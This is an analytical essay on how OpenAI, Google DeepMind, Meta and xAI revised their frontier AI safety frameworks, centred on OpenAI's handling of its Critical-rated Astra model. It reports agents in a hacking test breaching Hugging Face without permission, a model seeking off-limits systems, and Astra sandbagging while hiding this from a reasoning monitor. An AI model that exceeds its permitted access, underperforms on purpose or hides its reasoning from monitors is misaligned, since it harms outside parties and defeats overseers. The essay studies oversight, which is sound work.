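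At the end of the month Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company delayed its next model by six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

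## How did OpenAI change its safety framework, and what did it do when a model reached the top risk level?

No model had yet triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company withdrew it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in August 2026, when it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the highest risk level in its framework. OpenAI's obligations at that point depended on its April 2025 revision of the framework, which loosened most of the rules and tightened a few.

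### The 2025 revision

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, a day after it released its model GPT-4.1 without a system card. The framework's main terms compare with those of the 2023 beta as follows.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement | Weaker |
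| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Less informative |
| Release | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High model | Looser |
| Further development | Only if safeguards bring the rating down to high or below, apart from work that makes the model safer | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Depends on the reading |
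| Timing of tests | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, among other occasions | Before each major release, and during training if OpenAI foresees a severe risk | Weaker |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks they are warranted and can arrange them | Weaker |
| Misconduct by the model itself | One sentence, about models at the critical level | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Stronger |

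*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) gave most prominence to the removal of persuasion from the risks OpenAI tracks. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, which draw partly on Meta's framework. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet the criteria and instead addresses it through usage rules that restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of influence operations.

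Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to the old definition of critical persuasion, the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He seems right about the severity, since OpenAI itself wrote in 2023 that such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". OpenAI might have had a better case for arguing that persuasion is hard to measure, but it relied on its definition of severe harm.

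OpenAI also broke up the old category of autonomy. Under the 2023 rules, a model was rated critical if it could survive and copy itself in the wild with little instruction, and OpenAI could not have made it more capable without strong safeguards. In 2025 the company moved this ability to a list of research topics, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model can copy itself, OpenAI plans to turn the topic into a tracked category, so it would have to amend its rules before they constrained such a model. Anthropic had loosened its own rule on self-copying six months earlier.

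OpenAI also raised the threshold for the critical level in AI research. In 2023, a model reached that level if it could do such research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power. In 2025, a model had to either be a superhuman research scientist or produce a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A model could therefore meet the second condition only after months of accelerated progress.

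Cybersecurity is the exception, because the 2025 revision made the critical threshold easier to reach. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw unknown to the software's makers. In 2023, a critical model had to find and develop such exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could do. The 2025 version requires them only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Astra reached the threshold after the change.

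OpenAI said that it had dropped the low and medium levels because they had no operational role. This is odd, because medium had been the ceiling for release. Release now depends on whether OpenAI considers the remaining risk small enough, rather than on whether safeguards have brought a model down to a defined level. Mowshowitz regretted the loss of the lower levels because they had helped people compare how dangerous different models were. OpenAI did have a sensible technical argument. It had previously planned to rerun its capability tests on the safeguarded model, but it now called this approach flawed and promised to assess each safeguard directly.

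In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the site AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman said he thought the new version was clearly better organised. But he thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Both versions of the framework give the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, makes recommendations, but the chief executive can decide without it. In 2023 OpenAI planned to consult the board when choosing the panel's members, send the board a monthly report and hold safety drills at least once a year. The 2025 version dropped the first two plans without comment, and OpenAI said it was giving drills a lower priority. Staff gained the right to request a summary of test results, subject to limits on sensitive information, and the board can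 still reverse decisions.

None of OpenAI's models required these changes when it made them. OpenAI wrote at the time that even its most advanced models could not yet cause severe harm, with or without safeguards. But it also wrote that it was on the cusp of models that could, and in June 2025 its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. OpenAI therefore loosened the rule on release about two months before it was likely to need the looser version. It published its reasons in advance, and some of them are good, so the timing alone does not show whether OpenAI had learned something or wanted more freedom to release models.

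### The competitor clause

In version 2, OpenAI also gave itself permission to lower its safeguards in an area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
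- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which applied even if a rival was only on track to pass a threshold. The weakness of OpenAI's clause is its last condition, since being safer than a careless rival may not require much.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, which it would have had to announce publicly. When it released Astra, it relied on the quality of its own safeguards. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from competitors' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much this counted. The lack of an announcement therefore shows that OpenAI has not formally lowered its requirements, but does not rule out that competitors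 influenced them.

### A second framework for the law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an additional framework explaining how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar for serious harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The framework also covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI must present any material change to the framework to a board committee and publish its justification within 30 days.

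The document also restores much of the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed, now under the name harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has defined no risk tiers for it, so the category does not yet constrain the company much. Still, OpenAI dropped persuasion when the choice was entirely its own and restored a version of it thirteen months later in a document written to satisfy regulators. This is some evidence that developers need outside rules.

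The new framework's top tier for cybersecurity has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI may approve continued development whenever it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Only the Preparedness Framework, which no regulator asked for, contains an explicit instruction to halt development.

### What the Critical level required

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI also needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development, whether or not it planned to release the model.

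The word "specified" means that the halt can end once OpenAI has written down a standard it judges good enough. The framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when it tested Astra nearly sixteen months later.

OpenAI's 2023 framework described a similar hypothetical case, in which staff forecast that a model would become critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company would then stop training the model until it had safeguards that would keep the risk at high or below. An independent auditor, if OpenAI could find a suitable one, would confirm the result before development continued. OpenAI announced no such forecast for Astra, and issued its warning after it had built and tested the model.

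### From the breach to the release of Astra

The Astra decision followed a break-in in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the agents used another unreleased model, not Astra. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

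On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, but continued other work on Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

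OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

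Chief executive Sam Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment. OpenAI did not wait for Anthropic, its main rival, to slow down too. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

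On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run under its new safety and security requirements, though it still held back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that access went first to customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, and to other selected customers, with paid subscribers to follow. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI allowed defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but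 blocked users from creating exploits for the time being.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI gave up training time, computing power and some use of its product. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify either. It had announced no release date for Astra before the slowdown, so outsiders cannot work out how late the model was. The delay came when, according to Constellation Research, OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals.

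OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, although the share varies a lot between jobs. That percentage is relative to the computing power used for running those models (inference), not for updating their weights or for OpenAI's work as a whole. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and all other internal use of Astra with tools.

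OpenAI also expects staff to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority monitoring alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It added similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, again at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a significant compute cost. The two-week pause is over, but OpenAI will pay for the monitoring as long as it keeps it, and a company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen something cheaper.

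It is unclear how much of this OpenAI did because of the Critical threshold. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. This suggests that it would have paused some training even if Astra had scored lower. The threshold more directly explains the broader monitoring of Astra, the strictest security controls, the paused Astra work and the limits on access. News coverage often treated all of this as a single pause, which may overstate the threshold's effect.

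### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI deserves credit for applying the threshold when it could have argued against doing so. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a widely used browser in a build that lacked some of the usual defences, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

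Irregular, an outside security company, also found a large improvement. In its test of attacks on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company determined to avoid the Critical label could have cited that result, or argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Williams and Freund had identified the same temptation in Anthropic's case, and OpenAI mostly resisted it.

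OpenAI's 7 August announcement is better evidence about self-enforcement than its 1 September announcement, because in August OpenAI did not yet know how long the work on safeguards would take. By 1 September the safeguards were ready, and OpenAI announced them along with the Critical rating, so the rating no longer prevented a release.

On a strict reading, though, OpenAI paused less than its rule required. In its legal framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If that practice applied to Astra, all further development should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI let work that met its new controls continue. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, most research and product work went on.

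OpenAI has two possible defences. First, it did not formally rate Astra as Critical until September, so perhaps the halt never applied. Second, the controls it listed on 7 August might count as the required standard, in which case it only had to stop work that fell short of them. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also prefer targeted measures that disrupt as little as possible.

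Both defences are arguable, but generous to OpenAI. The first would let a company avoid a halt by testing more slowly. The second is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own account of 18 August, in which it was still defining and introducing stronger requirements in the weeks after the breach. In its three main posts about the slowdown, OpenAI described its duty as strengthening safeguards and did not mention the instruction to halt.

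OpenAI also judged its own compliance. An internal report on the safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, which made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public received a summary. Several outside organisations tested Astra before release, but OpenAI did not need their approval.

OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. But Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what that reasoning reveals. In one test, OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it could not complete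 its tests of Astra working as an agent.

OpenAI published these results itself. It also noted that Astra had hidden its reasoning mainly when instructed to, and that it respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor. The decision to release Astra may well have been right, but it depended on a difficult judgment about whether a model with new abilities was safe enough, and the people making that judgment also wanted to sell the model.

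The Astra case is therefore good evidence that a threshold can influence a developer even when following it is expensive. OpenAI disclosed the problem within a day, slowed down while a major rival did not, and apparently acted without a government order. The case is weaker evidence that a developer will keep the exact promise it made. OpenAI did what it thought the danger required, which is roughly what the argument from self-interest predicts. The written rule seems to have given OpenAI a reason to act without determining how much it had to do.

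### Why not in July?

One could also argue that OpenAI should have begun a general pause after the breach, without needing Astra's test results. By July, an OpenAI model had already attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, without permission. If Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, the attack was arguably evidence of Critical capability by itself.

OpenAI later recreated the conditions of the test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products, tried to reach the off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI believes its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach, which suggests that they were not fully in place during the test. OpenAI had focused its research monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

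In OpenAI's defence, it did stop some work immediately, and the two-week training pause also followed the breach. But it has not given the dates of the pause and did not mention it in its 7 August announcement. Its explanations are also hard to reconcile. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it linked the training pause to the incident.

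This is partly a result of the framework's rules, which require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches a certain level of ability, not when it escapes its controls. In 2025 OpenAI had warned that a model able to bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it runs, could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. Yet it listed this danger under the High level, where no halt applies. If OpenAI finds evidence that safeguards are failing, the framework requires it only to check the evidence and review the safeguards. OpenAI could therefore keep training after a real break-in without violating its rules, even though strong test results alone required a halt.

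### The rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the framework, building on and extending the current version. It plans to cover safeguards across training and deployment together and to involve outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connected the rewrite to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to constrain the company invites suspicion, although OpenAI had said since 2025 that it would need to update the framework before reaching Critical. It still began the rewrite too late.

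The new rules could be stricter, for example by requiring a halt after a serious loss of control or giving an outsider a say in ending a halt. They could also replace the halt with a general duty to have adequate safeguards, which would match what OpenAI did with Astra and leave it more freedom next time. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. The Astra system card, last updated on 29 September, still uses the 2025 thresholds, and the instruction to halt at Critical formally remains in force.

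## Did Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI retreat too, and what do reviewers of all the companies find?

In September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its plainest wording about stopping development, and Meta did the same in April 2026. In the same period, both companies also tightened several rules and began to cover dangers they had left out. They had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI, so they had less to withdraw. xAI had even less to withdraw. Reviewers found in 2026 that it had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

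### How Google DeepMind's hold disappeared

In May 2024 Google DeepMind left itself a choice between putting work on hold and taking other steps if safeguards were not ready. Some readers thought this left little to retreat from. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the week before the Seoul summit, said the company's framework "doesn't contain commitments". That is slightly too harsh, because whichever step the company chose, it aimed to ensure that no model reached a critical threshold without appropriate security.

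The next three versions changed both the wording about holds and the role of other developers.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Other developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps with the same aim | No condition |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Its response "may involve" a hold | Its adoption of its own protocols "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones |
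| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold, but public release waits until an internal body accepts the safeguards | No general condition, but the company may compare its safeguards with those on rival models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had a broader competitor clause than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google DeepMind set no conditions for using the clause, so it did not have to verify what its rivals were doing, announce that it was relying on the clause, or remain more careful than they were. The framework also described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, a year before Anthropic made a similar distinction in its policy.

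Google DeepMind (2025) justified this by calling security a "collective-action problem", in which one company's precautions achieve much less if others do not take them. This is a good argument about theft, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal an equally capable one elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a model that might undermine human control, because a company that monitors its own model reduces the danger from that model whatever its rivals do.

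Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) no longer had the general clause, but the comparison with rivals moved into individual decisions about whether a model is safe enough to release. The company may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. This is narrower than making the whole framework conditional, but it may be easier to use, since one careless rival can lower the standard for a release and the company does not have to announce it.

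Suppose a model becomes able to give serious help with cyberattacks while the protection of its weights is still below the recommended standard. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind should not have let the model reach that point. Under version 2.0, it could have paused or carried on. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, it may keep training if it judges its security adequate on other grounds, for instance because its security measures match those other companies use for similar models. It needs safeguards against customer misuse only before releasing the model outside the company.

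That last rule makes some sense, since outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access. But this depends on good security, and the company can now consider its security adequate if it is no worse than its rivals'.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced version 3.0 as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. The document links to the earlier versions but does not list the changes, so readers could discover that the hold was missing only by comparing the texts. The company weakened its promise less openly than Anthropic did in its long explanation of February 2026, though the company's promise was also much weaker to begin with.

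### Fewer numbers and more subjects

Google DeepMind also made some of its thresholds vaguer. In 2024, a model reached the first threshold for AI research if it could significantly speed up a leading laboratory's work, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the example became a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025 the threshold has required progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates, without giving a figure. It also requires that the model has been used to cause the acceleration, while earlier versions required only that the model be able to cause it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but the framework has no number that outsiders could check this against.

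The same revision removed the number from the threshold for cyberattacks. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold. Now it reaches the threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A vague threshold could be stricter than a precise one if the company interprets it cautiously, but it is harder for outsiders to hold the company to it.

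Google DeepMind had removed other rules in version 2.0. It stopped aiming to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and wrote instead that it intended to test them regularly. It also dropped a threshold for models that help experts create new biological threats, and another for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves. It reasoned that its new section on deceptive models covered most of the danger from self-copying models. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all relaxed or removed their rules on models with these abilities between October 2024 and April 2025.

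The company also made substantial additions. Version 2.0 gave each misuse and AI research threshold a recommended security level, filling a gap Karnofsky had pointed out in 2024. It also required a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before the general release of any model that had crossed a misuse threshold. In version 3.0 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. It called this threshold exploratory but assigned it a security level.

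Version 3.0 also covered the company's own use of its models. If a model crossed a threshold for AI research, an internal body had to accept the safety case before staff could use the model on a large scale. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" use, which includes building internal security systems or automating AI research. This seems an improvement, because a small deployment in a sensitive role can be more dangerous than a large one elsewhere.

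The same version tightened security for the thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and a security team on call at all hours. Anthropic had weakened its own commitment on insiders in May 2025, a week before it launched Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind changed its mind more than once about models that might deceive their operators:

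- In version 2.0 it set two thresholds. A model reached the first if, without further safeguards, the company could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached the second if monitoring its reasoning was no longer enough to rule this out.
- In version 3.0 it kept both but labelled them illustrative, and did not tie them to any decision about whether a risk was acceptable.
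- In version 3.1 it kept only the first, as one of two new "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The company must now assess such a model periodically, and must add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

The rule for the first stage is now firmer, but the second stage has no separate threshold. This gap is unfortunate, given how often Astra got past such a monitor in OpenAI's test.

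Version 3.1 also undercuts the idea of if-then commitments by letting the company wait to determine specific safeguards until "when a T/CCL is reached", meaning a tracked or critical threshold. The reason given is that the company cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need. But a developer that waits until then will be choosing its safeguards when it has the most to lose from strict ones.

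A GovAI staff member, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update a meaningful improvement. The reviewer welcomed the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but found the governance section thin because it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 3.1 was the only version that came without a press release. It was still the latest version in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

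Google has held a model back even without a commitment to do so. On 30 September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Meta's change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

Meta published its first framework shortly before the summit in France. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI rules, dates it to 3 February 2025. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* described two main rules. Meta would keep a high-risk model inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model posed a critical risk, Meta would stop developing it and restrict access to a small number of experts.

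The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the rule for high-risk models, but the instruction for critical models is now "Develop with Mitigations". A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of Meta's threat scenarios. A model is also critical if releasing it would uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk sufficiently in the planned setting.

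This is a smaller change than the new label suggests. Meta says the security a critical model needs is incompatible with active development, and that it will continue only once it has finished its risk assessments and validated its safeguards. Such a model would therefore still halt work, at least for a while. But Meta gives two different conditions for resuming. One passage requires safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate or lower, while the table of thresholds requires only that the risk be "within acceptable levels", which a company in a hurry would prefer. Meta also promises to protect a critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", a strange limit on security for the most dangerous models.

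Meta added more than it removed. The main additions are:

- **Loss of control.** Meta now looks for two failures that could lead to a catastrophe, losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Its scenarios include a model that behaves differently under test and one that disables its monitors.
- **Public reports.** Meta promises a preparedness report in connection with each closed or open release of a new frontier model, with test results, safeguards, known weaknesses and the reasons for releasing it.
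- **Internal use.** Meta will regularly assess the catastrophic risk from models that only its staff use, and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate".
- **Responsibility.** The chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk decide on releases. Meta is also developing a protocol through which employees can anonymously report breaches of the framework.

The reports are the most valuable of these, because outsiders can see whether Meta has published one. Meta's first, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), is dated 28 April 2026. Meta unveiled the model on 8 April (Fortune, 2026) and announced the report the same day, so the later date may be that of a revised edition.

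Meta published the new framework on the same day as Muse Spark. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and listed the additions, but did not mention the changed instruction for critical models. Meta did not report that Muse Spark had come close to the critical level, and wrote that the model lacked the autonomous capability needed to pose a loss-of-control risk. Despite the timing, the weaker rule therefore does not appear to have made this launch possible, though it may make a later one easier.

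### xAI had little to withdraw

xAI signed the Seoul commitments, including the promise to hold back any model whose risks it could not contain. It later published a framework of its own. Judging by the verdict of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI has not turned that promise into a working rule. They found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to decisions about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found no data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

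The institute does not list xAI among the companies that weakened a pause commitment, most likely because xAI's framework had no firm commitment to weaken. Judging developers by their revisions can therefore favor those that commit to less. Anthropic made the most demanding promise and has the most conspicuous retreat, while a company that never ties its thresholds to a decision can avoid a visible retreat altogether. xAI is arguably a worse case for self-enforcement than Anthropic, because it had already accepted the obligation in Seoul, and neither fear of catastrophe nor concern for its reputation led it to write that obligation into its own rules.

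### The end of the bans on military work

Safety frameworks mostly deal with what a model can do, and companies set out acceptable uses in other documents. Google's frameworks, for example, cover only the most serious risks from its models and leave the rest to its wider safety practices and its AI Principles. Companies can therefore drop an important restriction without changing their safety frameworks.

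According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral, a French developer, in actively seeking defence partnerships. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, remarking on how much the old prohibitions have changed.

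These reversals are harder to explain as learning than the changes to thresholds. A developer that finds a test misleading has a reason to replace it, but no test of a model could show that a ban on military use was mistaken. The companies may have changed their minds for reasons other than money, such as worry about rival states, but lifting the bans also gave them access to a large customer. The reversals are evidence against the broad motive, since concern for reputation did not preserve the bans. They provide little evidence about the narrow motive, because a company can work for an army without expecting to cause a catastrophe that would destroy the company.

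Some developers kept narrower limits. Anthropic still rules out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost a Pentagon contract over these restrictions. But such limits are hard to check. The institute recounts that interviewers pressed Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that its use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer that knows so little about how a customer uses its model has to rely largely on the customer to respect its limits.

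### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against absolute standards, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

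| Company | Score, out of 4.3 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F |
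| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, so its apparent decline could come from one reviewer marking slightly more harshly. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Larger gaps are more informative, such as the wide lead that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have over the other companies. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

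The reviewers' most important finding for self-enforcement is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines, and that some had made restraint depend on competitors. They judged that these changes had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

The companies' own texts support this, but "weakened or voided" covers changes of very different sizes. Anthropic withdrew its promise altogether, while OpenAI kept an instruction to halt and made it easier to satisfy. The institute seems to recognise the difference, because in its main recommendations it asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore what they had said about pausing.

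The grades hardly reflect the retreat. Anthropic gave up the strongest promise of the four and still received the best grade for its framework, presumably because the reviewers valued its detail and its provisions for outside review. The index mainly measures how good a company's practices are, rather than whether it keeps its promises, so a company that kept a modest promise could still score badly.

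The Future of Life Institute also quotes one of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Most of the companies' written policies don't go that far. Google DeepMind and Meta still require someone inside the company to find the risk acceptable before a release. Russell's description best fits Anthropic's policy, which would in principle let the company judge the overall risk too high and still go ahead because its rivals would.

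### How far to trust the index

The institute is not a neutral observer. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Tegmark complaining that US AI companies are less regulated than restaurants. Two months later, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. Axios noted that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One reviewer founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation, though others are academics who work on governance or machine learning.

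This outlook directly affects at least two of the 37 indicators. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute lists among its projects. A developer could reasonably disagree with that statement and still keep every promise it had made.

The reviewers also relied mostly on public documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A company that does careful work in private will therefore score too low, and one that describes its procedures well may score too high. These errors matter a great deal for judgments about safety teams or the quality of testing, but much less for the finding about pause commitments, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

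Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The argument about customers adding controls is somewhat convincing for ordinary harms but less so for catastrophic ones, because a customer who wants to misuse a model will not add controls to it.

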